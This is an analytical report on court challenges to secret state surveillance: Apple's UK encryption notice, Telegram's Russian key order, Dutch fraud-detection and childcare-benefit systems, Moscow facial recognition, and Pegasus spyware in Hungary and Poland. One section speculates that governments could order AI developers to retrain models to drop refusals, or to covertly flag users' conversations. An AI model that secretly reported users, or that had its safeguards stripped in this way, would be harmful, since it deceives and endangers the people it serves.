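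In January 2025, Apple received a notice about Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups on the user's own devices, so that Apple cannot read them. The *Washington Post* reported the notice on 7 February. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, a later court filing showed that the notice covered iCloud users worldwide. Apple would not break the setting, but stopped offering it in Britain in February. Its customers there lost the protection before any judge had considered whether the notice was lawful, and new users still cannot turn the setting on. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group, cites an estimate by the consumer group Which? that about 40 million people in the country use iCloud, though only some would have chosen the setting.

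The home secretary wanted Apple's challenge to be as secret as Yahoo's, without even a public notice that a hearing was taking place. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal called that "a truly extraordinary step" and refused, according to its judgment in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). In April 2025 it also published the names of the parties and roughly what the case was about. Ten media organisations, including the BBC, had argued for openness, as had the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International. The tribunal kept all of them out of the hearing but appointed a barrister to put their arguments. Yahoo had no such advocate when the judges in its case read documents it could not see.

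Liberty and Privacy International brought their own claim. In July 2025 the tribunal told the government and Apple to agree on "assumed facts", so that lawyers could argue in public about whether a notice like the reported one would be lawful. Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* that this forced everyone to pretend the order did not exist. Assumed facts let a court settle a point of law in the open, but the answer depends on how well the assumptions match a document that most of the parties cannot read. The tribunal also refused to let WhatsApp join the case, although the company could receive a notice of its own.

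Diplomatic pressure produced results before the courts did. Trump had compared the British demand to something China would do, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order a month earlier, this time aimed at British users, and that the US government was no longer pressing the issue. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple had to start again in July 2026. American pressure seems to have done more than the litigation to narrow the order, but it helped the people the American government cared about and left British users no better off.

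The tribunal ruled again on 19 November 2026 and confirmed, against the home secretary's wishes, that she had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri write that no British court had publicly done this before with any specific surveillance order. The judges did not give up deference. They still had to accept the government's view of a security risk unless it was irrational or legally flawed, and the government lost anyway, because its evidence was poor:

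- Its witness said that officials had consistently refused to confirm or deny the notice, yet *The Times* had cited Home Office sources who confirmed it. The government said that it had looked for the source of the leak and found none, but gave no details of the search, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026).
- The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press, as Crane's *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (2026) records.
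- The government had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general, though two members of Congress wrote to the tribunal that it had forbidden the company to discuss the matter in detail with Congress.
- It could not show that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any harm.

A 2025 High Court decision had prepared the way for the Apple ruling. After the Security Service gave false evidence in another case, the High Court held that judges owe respect to a security assessment only if they can trust how officials prepared it. This approach is much closer to Judge Lin's reading of the Pentagon's memorandum than to the Washington appeals court's. It shows that a court can defer to the government about the danger while still checking whether the government is telling the truth. But the Apple ruling depended heavily on leaks. If nobody in London or Washington had talked, the government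 could have argued much more convincingly that confirming the notice would reveal something new.

The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It heard the September argument in three parts: one in public, one without the campaign groups, and one without the groups or Apple. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the trial is expected in the first half of 2027 and will probably follow much the same pattern.

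The British government has a serious argument for such orders. It told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that a judge can authorise the police to search a suspect's home or open their post, and that it sees no reason why the online world should be different. It added that such decisions should be made by elected governments and judges, and not "in the boardrooms of technology companies". But a search warrant affects one house, whereas if Apple must be able to read any British account on demand, it cannot offer any British customer storage that Apple itself cannot open.

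### Telegram and the Russian keys

On 12 July 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered the messaging company Telegram to supply whatever was needed to decrypt the messages of terrorism suspects. The order listed six phone numbers, cited six court decisions issued two days earlier, and gave Telegram a week to reply by email, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Telegram answered that the six people had used its end-to-end encrypted "secret chats", to which it held no keys, so it could comply only by weakening encryption for everyone. Its founder, Pavel Durov, later said instead that the numbers had no active accounts. These explanations are hard to reconcile, and a court that took the dispute seriously would have tried to establish which was true.

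Telegram could speak freely and had no trouble finding lawyers. Durov advertised for them publicly, said he had 200 offers within two days, and chose Agora, a Russian human rights group. But Telegram got no relief from the courts, which rejected its argument that the constitution protects private correspondence on the platform, as The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Says Online Messages Are Not Protected Under Secrecy of Correspondence* (2018) reported. Thirty-five users sued separately, arguing that the keys would let the FSB read anyone's messages without the judicial approval that Russian law requires. Ten days later a Moscow court dismissed their case, solely on the ground that the order did not affect their rights.

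The Russian proceedings were more open than Yahoo's, but the court examined less. The judges on the secret American court read long classified files and wrote a reasoned opinion, whereas the Moscow court avoided the question. Publicity and a free choice of lawyer are of little use if the judge will not examine the order.

Telegram's leverage was that its app was hard to block. Its fine was only about $14,000 (The Moscow Times, 2018), roughly what Yahoo would have owed for its first 80 minutes of defiance. In April 2018 a Russian court ordered a block on the app, and the regulator tried to enforce it by cutting off more than 19 million internet addresses. Many belonged to Amazon and Google, so the block disrupted shops and banks while Telegram went on working. By 2020 the Russian government was using Telegram to publish information about Covid-19. The regulator lifted the ban that June, saying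 the company was willing to help with investigations into extremism. It is not clear what Telegram promised. In February 2026 the regulator said it was slowing the service down because Telegram had broken Russian law.

One of the 35 users, Anton Podchasov, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in February 2024. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal database run by a Council of Europe body, the court let him bring the complaint even though he had no evidence that anyone had read his messages. The US Supreme Court had turned the *Clapper* plaintiffs away for lack of such evidence. The European court found that the Russian law violated the right to private life, and that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because weakening the encryption would expose every user.

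The court awarded Podchasov no compensation beyond the finding itself. Russia had already left the court's system after the Council of Europe expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and had passed a law to ignore later judgments. The ruling may matter more in Britain, where judges must take the European court's decisions into account. Apple and the campaign groups can cite it at the trial in 2027. The Home Office can reply that the Russian law gave the FSB round-the-clock remote access with few safeguards, while in Britain a judge must approve each warrant and the state has no direct access to Apple's systems. That argument is stronger on access to stored data than on encryption, because weakening encryption causes harm whatever the safeguards on access.

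### How such an order might reach an AI developer

No court appears to have ruled publicly on a secret order to an AI developer for its model, so any prediction of how a court would rule is an inference from these cases and the laws behind them.

Users' conversations with a chatbot are the easiest target, and the most similar to what the US government wanted from Yahoo. The successor to the Protect America Act covers communications services and companies that store or process data for the public, and Congress widened the definition in 2024, so it probably covers a large chatbot company. Such a company would have a weaker defence than Apple or Telegram, which could say that they did not hold the keys. A model normally has to read a question unencrypted to answer it, usually on the developer's own servers. A developer could keep less data by deleting conversations quickly or running the model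 on the user's device, but the British notice shows that a government can order a company to change its design.

An order to alter an AI model would resemble the demands on Apple. A government might want a version that no longer refuses certain tasks, or one that reports users who ask about particular subjects. In Britain, the power to order this would depend on whether the developer counts as a telecommunications operator, which the 2016 Act defines broadly. In the United States, the San Bernardino case left open whether the government can compel a company to make such changes, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic never reached a judge. Apple told the court in 2016 that the FBI's software would take six to ten engineers up to four weeks. Retraining a model to stop refusing can take less work, so an AI developer would have little basis for arguing that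 the order was too burdensome.

People outside the company might not notice the alteration, because a chatbot that quietly flagged some conversations would look the same as before. Apple's customers could at least see that a setting had disappeared. A gag order would also stop the developer from explaining the change. The developer could copy Apple and withdraw the product instead of complying, but that works best against a foreign government whose market it can do without. Anthropic or OpenAI could hardly withdraw from the United States, or count on a friendly foreign government to put pressure on the US government, as the US did on the UK.

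The most serious order would be one for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Telegram objected that a demand about six people would open everyone's messages, and an order for weights would be similarly broad. Once a state has a copy, it can run the model on any task and retrain it to drop its restrictions without the developer's help, so no later order would come before a court. Some of this has already happened by agreement, since Anthropic cannot access the models that the Pentagon has installed. But an installed model may still refuse requests and may come with hardware or contract limits, all of which an agency could remove if it had full possession of the weights.

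A court could help only if it acted before the developer handed over the model's weights, because the state could keep a hidden copy and go on using it. A stay would therefore matter more to an AI developer than it did to Yahoo, which was denied one. The developer's lawyers could read the classified case for the order only if the executive let them keep their security clearances.

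## Challenges by the people targeted: Dutch benefit checks and Moscow's cameras

Yahoo, Apple and Telegram knew what the government wanted because it had to send them an order, but a person picked out by a state's own system often gets no notice. In the Netherlands, where the courts were not under attack, judges in The Hague struck down a system for detecting welfare fraud. But for eight years the country's highest administrative court upheld ruinous demands that parents repay childcare benefit. In Moscow, the courts did not protect a protester whom the police had apparently traced by facial recognition.

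### SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (risk indication system), let Dutch authorities combine files they held separately and search them for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It gained a statutory basis in 2014 and grew out of cruder projects. In one that started in 2005, officials in 65 municipalities compared welfare recipients' water consumption with their declared living arrangements. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how the later system worked:

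- Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister of social affairs to run SyRI, usually on particular neighbourhoods.
- They supplied data from up to 17 categories, including work, tax, housing, property and fines. A separate agency replaced names with codes and linked the files.
- A risk model gave points for each warning sign it found, with more points for rarer signs. A total that reached a preset cut-off counted as a possible hit.
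- Analysts at the labour inspectorate checked the hits for errors, and the minister sent a "risk report" on each remaining person or company to the bodies that had asked.

The minister could keep a report for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

The government disclosed only a few examples of warning signs. One was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. Suppose the garages earned four points, the vehicles three, and the cut-off was six. Neither would have reached the cut-off alone, but a person with both would have become a fraud suspect. To contest that, the person would have needed to know the signs, the points and the cut-off, which the government kept secret.

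In March 2018 a coalition sued the state. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, privacy groups and an association of psychotherapy practices, and a trade union federation joined later. Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, filed a brief against SyRI and afterwards called the ruling a "clear victory", according to *Briefly Noted* (2020). The court rejected as inadmissible the claims of two writers and of a council representing benefit clients, but it let the other organisations sue without showing that SyRI had flagged any particular person. Under the rule that the US Supreme Court applied in *Clapper*, a court might well have dismissed the case for lack of that proof.

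The claimants called SyRI a dragnet that used self-learning algorithms, while the government called it a simple decision tree for spotting discrepancies between existing records. The judges could not tell who was right because the government would not disclose the risk model, saying that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. This is a real concern, since a published list of warning signs would help careful fraudsters most.

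On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the law on SyRI breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The law did not explain which facts could raise a person's score, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data. The court did not object to linking data to fight fraud. It accepted the government's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, allowed the legislature some latitude, and did not require proof that SyRI worked.

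The judges also saw a risk of discrimination. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The model might have treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, and the court had no way to find out.

The claimants won without learning whether the model was biased. The court refused to make the government disclose the model, partly because they could seek disclosure in a separate administrative case, and it refused to order the deletion of all the data. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal and that Rotterdam and several other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The government probably found the defeat easy to accept because it had run only about five projects since the law took effect.

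### The childcare benefit repayments

Much more money was at stake in the Dutch childcare allowance, which paid over €3 billion to 656,000 parents in 2019. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, paid it in advance, and parents had to account for it afterwards. They also had to pay part of the cost of childcare, on average about €1,800 of €6,500 in 2019.

From 2013 the office used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked high-scoring ones by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The office also investigated parents as a group when it suspected the childminding agency they used.

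Under a rule known as "all or nothing", parents who could not prove, when checked, that they had paid the full cost of a year's childcare lost the whole allowance for that year. A parent with the average costs and allowance who could not prove €300 of the payments would have owed the entire €4,700 allowance, whereas a proportionate rule might have required repayment of about €217. One parent who could not account for €190 had to repay thousands. The office often claimed back several years' allowances at once, so a family's debt could reach tens of thousands of euros.

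Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 as victims and set a basic payment of €30,000 for each, which comes to about €1.2 billion before any further compensation. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### Why the highest court took eight years to step in

The judicial division of the Raad van State (Council of State), the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule from 2011 until October 2019, although no politician had packed it or threatened its judges. The division examined its own role in the cases in a 2021 Raad van State report, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases").

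The law did not specify what should happen to parents who could prove only some of their payments, and the judges adopted the benefits office's strict reading. This reading seemed sensible in the first cases, including one in which the parents could account for only €1,600 of €60,000. The legislature had also deliberately left out a hardship clause, although the advisory division of the Raad van State had warned that the scheme needed one. The benefits office argued that parents would have no incentive to pay their share if they risked losing only that share. Politicians were also demanding tougher action against benefit fraud at the time, and the judges later acknowledged that this climate had influenced them.

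From about 2015 the shortfalls that reached the higher court were much smaller, but its judges felt bound by their earlier reading. The district court in Rotterdam had already been asking parents to repay only in proportion to what they could not prove. It explained its reasons in a letter, which judges from both courts discussed at an informal meeting in February 2014. The higher court never answered the letter, and its rulings did not address Rotterdam's arguments. Some of its judges and legal staff later recalled that colleagues stressed consistency so much that it was hard to voice unease about the outcomes.

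The judges also believed what the benefits office told them. When they asked how repayment would affect a family, the office's representatives said that parents could pay in 24 monthly instalments according to their means, after which the office would not collect the rest. In practice, the office ignored some of the parents' other debts when it worked out what they could afford. Disputes over forced collection went to the civil courts, so the judges who upheld the debts saw little of what happened to the families next.

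In about a hundred cases from 2015 onwards, the judges helped the two sides settle. The settlements gave those parents a fairer result but made changing the rule seem less urgent, and nobody told the lower courts about them.

The court did sometimes rule against the benefits office. On 8 March 2017 it found that the office had acted unlawfully by abruptly stopping payments to parents it was investigating. Two days later a legal coordinator at the office wrote in a memo that officials had cut off about 300 people on the wrong legal basis and left their objections unanswered for two years, and advised compensating them. The tax authority ultimately did nothing with the memo, according to an inquiry by the consultancy PwC, which the Raad van State cites.

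On 23 October 2019 the court held that repayments must be proportionate, and it gave parents who had already lost a way to reopen their cases. It did so by reading the same legal provisions differently, and its judges now say they could and should have done this earlier. They apologised for failing to give parents the protection they were entitled to expect. Some legal scholars still defend the strict reading, and a judge who disregards a harsh but clear law takes over the legislature's job. But this law was unclear, so the court did not have to follow the benefits office.

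Independence allowed the judges to change course and admit publicly that they had been wrong, which a captured court would be unlikely to do. It did not make them question what the government told them. The parliamentary motion *Motie van de leden Van Nispen en Omtzigt* (2021) raised a different concern, that the Raad van State may look partial because it both advises the government and judges its disputes with citizens. That double role explains little here, since the advisory division had argued for the hardship clause that would have let the judges help.

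Parliament's inquiry into the scandal had also criticised the court. The court's president, Van Ettekoven (2021), replied that it was decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to assess the highest administrative judges on points of law. Such criticism can start an attack on a court, but here it prompted the judges to examine their own work.

Most of the parents never got a ruling from the highest court. It decided 1,591 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020. Even if each had concerned a different victim, only about one in 25 of the parents the government now recognises as victims would have had a ruling. Schuurmans (2021), a law professor at Leiden who was an outside adviser to the court's inquiry, was shocked by how often claimants gave up. They withdrew 21.2% of appeals before the hearing and another 5.1% at or after it. Some probably withdrew because the office had given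 in. But a family with a large debt to the state can hardly afford a long lawsuit, and once the highest court had accepted the rule, a lawyer could not honestly promise much.

### Nikolay Glukhin and the Moscow cameras

Moscow had more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition in September 2017, and by September 2020 all of its roughly 175,000 public cameras had it. The activist Alena Popova sued the city over the system in 2019, and a Moscow court dismissed her claim in November of that year. She and the opposition politician Vladimir Milov then sued over the use of facial recognition at a rally, and they lost in March 2020. The city maintained that its cameras did not process biometric personal data, because the system did not itself identify anyone.

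Nikolay Glukhin's case shows why that answer was inadequate. On 23 August 2019 he rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The police found pictures of this on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in the pictures identified Glukhin, but within two days officers had his name and home address. They arrested him at an underground station on 30 August and, by his account, told him the facial recognition cameras had identified him.

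Russian law lets one person protest without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A district court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object and fined Glukhin the maximum of 20,000 roubles (about €283). He appealed, arguing that the police had identified him with investigative powers that the law reserves for crimes, and his offence was administrative. Russia's Constitutional Court had interpreted those powers the same way in 1998. The Moscow City Court upheld the fine, saying that the police had gathered the evidence under a different law. Like the Dutch parents, Glukhin got a hearing on what he had done, but the judges did not examine how the state had singled him out.

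He then went to the European Court of Human Rights, where he had to overcome a lack of evidence. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition or to tell the people they had used it on. The court's *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) quotes research by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, which found that police files on protesters never mentioned the technology. Officers typically wrote only that they had "identified" someone in a photograph.

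The European judges asked the Russian government whether it had used facial recognition on Glukhin, and it did not answer. They concluded that it had, because the police had identified him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. The government had also defended its actions by citing a decree providing for cameras in the underground that could identify people.

On 4 July 2023 the court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It held that live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification, and found no justification for using it to pursue a peaceful man over a minor offence. It did not decide whether the police may ever use the technology, so the ruling does not settle cases about violent crime or terrorism.

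Russia had left the court's system, but the court could still rule on events before 16 September 2022. The Russian government had stopped communicating with it in March of that year. The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in legal costs, but he had little prospect of collecting the money because Russia had decided to ignore such judgments. The legal costs were more than twenty times the €283 fine, and most people would pay the fine rather than spend years contesting it. Like the Telegram ruling, the judgment is more useful in the countries that remain in the Convention.

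### How a secret model obstructs review

When an official refuses a benefit, a judge can compare the reasons with the facts and the law, but the case file may never show that a model chose the person for investigation. The legal question in a Dutch parent's appeal was whether the parent could prove the payments, so the judge did not need to ask why the office had chosen to check that parent. A discriminatory indicator in the model could therefore affect thousands of people without any of them having a reason to raise it in court.

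To check a model, a court needs to know more than that it exists. The Dutch government told the Hague court that the inspectorate had validated SyRI's risk models, but a judge would need the error rates to know what that meant. Suppose a model examines 10,000 people, of whom 200 are committing fraud. If it catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it flags 160 people correctly and 490 wrongly. A government could truthfully say that this model finds most fraud, although about three in four of the people it flags are innocent.

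The choice of where to use a model can also distort the evidence about it. If officials run it only in poor districts, they will find fraud only there, and the results will seem to justify the choice. A court can test whether the choice was justified only if the government has also checked a comparable sample of people elsewhere.

Some models are hard to explain even after full disclosure. SyRI, as the government described it, added up points, so a short table of signs and weights would have shown how it reached a score. The Hague District Court quoted an opinion in which the advisory division of the Raad van State warned that the users of a self-learning system do not understand why it finds a link. An agency that relies on such a system cannot properly justify its decisions. For a large modern AI model, a court would probably need an expert to test it, for instance by running it on pairs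 of files that differ only in the applicant's nationality. Few people appealing against a benefit decision could pay for that expert.

Both courts that ruled against a government here held its secrecy against it. The Hague judges could not verify SyRI, so they held that the law behind it lacked sufficient safeguards. The European judges could not see the police's methods, so they accepted Glukhin's account. This approach does not require a government to publish its fraud indicators. The Hague court accepted that other legal safeguards might make up for a lack of openness, and review by an independent body with full access to the model could be one of them. But the approach depends on judges who ask how a system works and draw conclusions when the government will not tell them. The Moscow courts did not ask, and for eight years the Dutch judges in the childcare cases mostly accepted the answers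 they got.

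## Poland and Hungary: captured courts and state spyware

The Dutch judges deferred too much to the benefits office, but no party had packed their court. In Hungary and Poland, the governing parties chose many of the judges who would rule on their governments' actions. Both governments also bought Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that secretly takes over a phone, reads its messages and can switch on its microphone. Its targets, like those of a secret risk model, rarely find out.

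### How Fidesz took control of Hungary's courts

Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010. BTI (2026), a survey of political change by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, attributes the victory largely to anger at the previous governing coalition. Two thirds is enough to rewrite Hungary's constitution, so Fidesz could make almost every change lawfully:

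- In July 2010 it changed the committee that nominates constitutional judges, so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement.
- In October 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees. Parliament passed the tax again in November and took most tax and budget laws out of the court's jurisdiction.
- In September 2011 the court grew from 11 judges to 15.
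- In January 2012 a new constitution took effect. Citizens lost the right to challenge any law they liked, and the retirement age for ordinary judges fell from 70 to 62. A new National Judicial Office took over the appointment and promotion of judges. Its first head, Tünde Handó, was married to a Fidesz politician who had helped to draft the constitution.
- In March 2013 parliament barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

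Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the early retirement rule for judges in July 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice found that November that the rule was age discrimination. By then the government had filled the leading posts, and few of the older judges got them back.

András Baka, whom parliament had elected president of the Supreme Court in 2009 for a six-year term, had publicly criticised the changes. The new constitution renamed his court, and a new rule required its president to have served at least five years as a judge in Hungary. His 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count, so he lost his post three and a half years early. In 2016 the European court found that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression and his right to go to court. It awarded him money but could not reinstate him.

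### Who could review surveillance in Hungary

Hungarian law let the justice minister approve secret surveillance for national security without asking a judge. Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, who worked for a watchdog group in Budapest, challenged this in 2012. The Constitutional Court, most of whose judges by then owed their seats to Fidesz, upheld the system in November 2013 and asked only that the minister give reasons.

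The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, holding in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) that the law let the state watch practically anyone and left the decision to a politician, with no adequate independent check. Hungary kept the minister in charge of these decisions, and its agencies later started using Pegasus under the same system.

The public learned about this in July 2021, when an international group of journalists reported on a leaked list of phone numbers that NSO's customers had apparently selected. About 300 were Hungarian, including those of journalists and lawyers, and technical tests found Pegasus on the phones of investigative reporters. In November, a senior Fidesz politician confirmed that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus.

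In January 2022 Hungary's data protection authority reported finding no unlawful use of the spyware. That June, prosecutors closed their own investigation because they had found no unauthorised surveillance. Neither body was well placed to rule against the government. Parliament had created the authority in 2012 to replace an independent commissioner, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that cutting short the commissioner's term broke EU law. The chief prosecutor was Péter Polt, a long-standing ally of Fidesz, who became president of the Constitutional Court in 2025.

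The official finding may still have been correct, because a law that lets a minister approve surveillance of practically anyone leaves few uses of spyware unlawful. An AI developer that had accepted an "all lawful uses" clause in Hungary would have had little basis for refusing to analyse what Pegasus collected. The only court that had called the law inadequate was the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

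### Facial recognition at banned gatherings

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed, in a single day, a law that let police ban gatherings that broke Hungary's rules against showing homosexuality to children. The law was aimed at Budapest Pride. Anyone who attended a banned event risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and police could use facial recognition to identify them. The law also let police use facial recognition for petty offences generally.

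On 14 April parliament amended the constitution to put the protection of children above every other right except the right to life. A constitutional judge hearing a marcher's challenge after that would have had to weigh the right to assemble against a right ranked above it. Even an independent judge would have found it difficult to rule for the marcher, so the government had little need for a captured court in this case.

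The EU's AI Act was a possible obstacle because, since February 2025, it had barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for serious matters such as terrorist threats or searches for missing people. The Hungarian government could argue that its system was not live because it compared stored pictures afterwards. Critics replied that a comparison made within minutes has the same effect on a crowd as live recognition.

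The police banned Pride, but the mayor of Budapest held it anyway on 28 June as a city event, and at least 100,000 people came. Maximum fines for 100,000 people would have totalled 20 billion forints, or about €50 million. Officers could not have checked that many people's papers, but cameras and software could in principle have identified many of them. The police announced in July that they would not penalise the participants, although prosecutors later charged the mayor. The size of the crowd and the political risk of fining it probably protected the marchers, since no court had. Neither would help someone at a protest of fifty people.

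### How Law and Justice took control in Poland

The Polish dispute began with an abuse by opponents of the right-wing Law and Justice party (PiS). In October 2015 the outgoing parliament, led by the centrist Civic Platform, hurriedly elected five judges to the 15-member Constitutional Tribunal. Three of the seats fell vacant in November, before the new parliament met, but the other two fell vacant only in December. PiS won the October election, refused to recognise any of the five judges and elected its own, whom President Andrzej Duda swore in. The Tribunal upheld the three November appointments and rejected the two December ones, as I-CONnect's *A new step in the Polish constitutional crisis* explains. PiS ignored the ruling, so three of its judges, whom Poles call *dublerzy* (understudies), took seats that already belonged to others.

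PiS then filled further vacancies as they arose, and at the end of 2016 one of its nominees, Julia Przyłębska, became the Tribunal's president. It turned next to the ordinary courts:

- In 2017 a new law let the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, replace the presidents of courts, and he replaced about 150 of them.
- That December parliament gave itself the power to choose the judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates new judges. Judges had chosen them before.
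- In 2018 the retirement age at the Supreme Court fell from 70 to 65, and the court gained a Disciplinary Chamber that could suspend judges and cut their pay.
- From February 2020 judges risked punishment for questioning whether the state had lawfully appointed a colleague.

In November 2020 the Disciplinary Chamber suspended Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge who had let journalists hear a ruling that embarrassed the governing party. He remained suspended for two years.

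### Resistance and the European courts

Polish judges and lawyers resisted much more than their Hungarian counterparts. In the Knight Institute podcast *Lawyering Without Law*, Kim Lane Scheppele, who worked at Hungary's Constitutional Court in the 1990s, says that Hungary's bar gave in while Poland's stood up to the government. When the president of the Polish Supreme Court refused to accept her forced retirement in 2018, hundreds of lawyers escorted her to work. In January 2020, thousands of judges and lawyers, many in robes, marched silently through Warsaw, according to The New Republic's *The Legal Professionals Planning to March Against Trump*.

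Scheppele's explanation for Hungary is that a lawyer who opposes the government in a captured court only ensures that the client loses. Courage may therefore account for less of the difference than it seems. Polish lawyers still had many independent judges to argue before, and they could use the EU's Court of Justice, which moved faster than it had for Hungary. In October 2018 the court ordered Poland to suspend the new retirement rules, and by the end of the year the government had reinstated the Supreme Court judges.

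The Disciplinary Chamber lasted longer. In July 2021 the EU court ruled that the disciplinary system broke EU law, and from that autumn it fined Poland €1 million a day for failing to suspend the chamber. Parliament abolished the chamber in July 2022, but the fines continued, at half the daily rate from April 2023, and came to more than €500 million in total. A state that depends on EU money will evidently give way on some points if the financial penalty is large enough. American courts have no comparable way to pressure their own government.

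The European courts had less effect on the Constitutional Tribunal. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Xero Flor, a turf company, because the Tribunal panel that rejected its case included a judge elected to an already filled seat and so was not a lawful court. That October the Tribunal ruled that parts of the EU treaties, as the EU court read them, conflicted with Poland's constitution. In December 2025 the EU court found that the Tribunal was not independent or impartial. Neither European ruling removed any of the Tribunal's judges.

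### The case for making judges accountable

PiS defended its changes as a way to make an unelected judiciary answer to the public. Judges chose most members of the council that picked new judges, and the party called them a "caste" that promoted its own and protected bad judges. It argued that Poland had never dealt properly with judges who had served the communist regime. Politicians choose judges in many democracies, and Spain's parliament elects the members of its judicial council. Polish courts were also slow, and many people who disliked PiS wanted to reform them.

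Orbán called his 2010 election victory a "revolution at the voting booths" and said it entitled him to remake the state, according to *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026). His defenders also appeal to sovereignty. *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty* (McCarthy, 2026), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation in Washington, describes the institutions of the Orbán years as barriers that helped protect Hungary from Brussels.

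The accountability argument is a good reason to change how future judges get their jobs, but a poor reason to end sitting judges' terms early or to ignore a ruling about who holds a seat. The comparison with Spain also leaves out the Spanish rule that the council's members need three fifths of the votes in parliament, which normally forces the main parties to agree. In Poland one party could fill the council alone. Judges chosen that way are more accountable to that party than to the voters, who may remove the party long before the judges' terms end.

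### Pegasus in Poland and the court that tried to stop the inquiry

Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau (CBA) bought Pegasus in 2017, largely with money from a fund for victims of crime. In December 2021 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, revealed that someone had used Pegasus against Krzysztof Brejza, who ran the main opposition party's campaign in the 2019 election, and against a lawyer and a prosecutor who had clashed with the government. In 2024 the new prosecutor general reported that the services had used it against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. PiS politicians said the services had used it lawfully against suspected criminals, with judges' approval.

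Polish law requires a court's permission for such surveillance, and judges had approved it. But the services did not disclose in their applications that they would use a program that takes over the whole phone. Many of those judges were independent, so capture of the courts does not explain this failure. They approved what the services described, much as the Dutch judges believed the benefits office.

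Even the CBA did not know everything that Pegasus was doing. In October 2026 Polish prosecutors published an analysis by the Internal Security Agency, which found that the CBA "did not have full control" of the system. *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the manufacturer, NSO, kept the server that infected phones and that the CBA lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts. Prime Minister Donald Tusk accused NSO of working with Israeli intelligence. He has political reasons to make the scandal look as large as possible, but the finding about passwords does not depend on his accusation. If the CBA could not verify what Pegasus did, a judge who relied on the CBA's word could not have known either.

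PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and in January 2024 the new parliament set up a committee to investigate Pegasus. PiS members of parliament asked the Constitutional Tribunal to stop the committee, and on 10 September 2024 the Tribunal ruled that the resolution creating it was unconstitutional. By then, PiS had chosen all of the Tribunal's judges. One of them, Bogdan Święczkowski, had been Poland's national prosecutor under PiS while the CBA was using the spyware, and he became the Tribunal's president that December.

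A court can have proper reasons to limit a parliamentary inquiry, because the majority may use one to harass its opponents, but this Tribunal had an obvious interest in the result. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja śledcza wskazała, kto ponosi polityczną odpowiedzialność za Pegasusa* (2026) reports that the committee went on to name Święczkowski, Ziobro, the former interior minister Mariusz Kamiński and his deputy, Maciej Wąsik, as politically responsible for the use of Pegasus. A judge with a comparable connection to one side would normally have to withdraw from a case, but no one can replace a whole court that has one.

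The ruling delayed the inquiry. The government did not recognise the Tribunal and the committee carried on, but witnesses could now cite the ruling as a legal reason to stay away. Ziobro did so until police brought him before the committee in September 2025. The committee's final report reached parliament on 1 December 2026. It runs to 700 pages, draws on 77 witnesses and led to criminal complaints against 11 people, according to naTemat's *Raport o Pegasusie i co dalej?*. PiS politicians call it revenge. The committee belongs to a parliament their opponents control, so its conclusions are political judgments until a criminal court tests the evidence.

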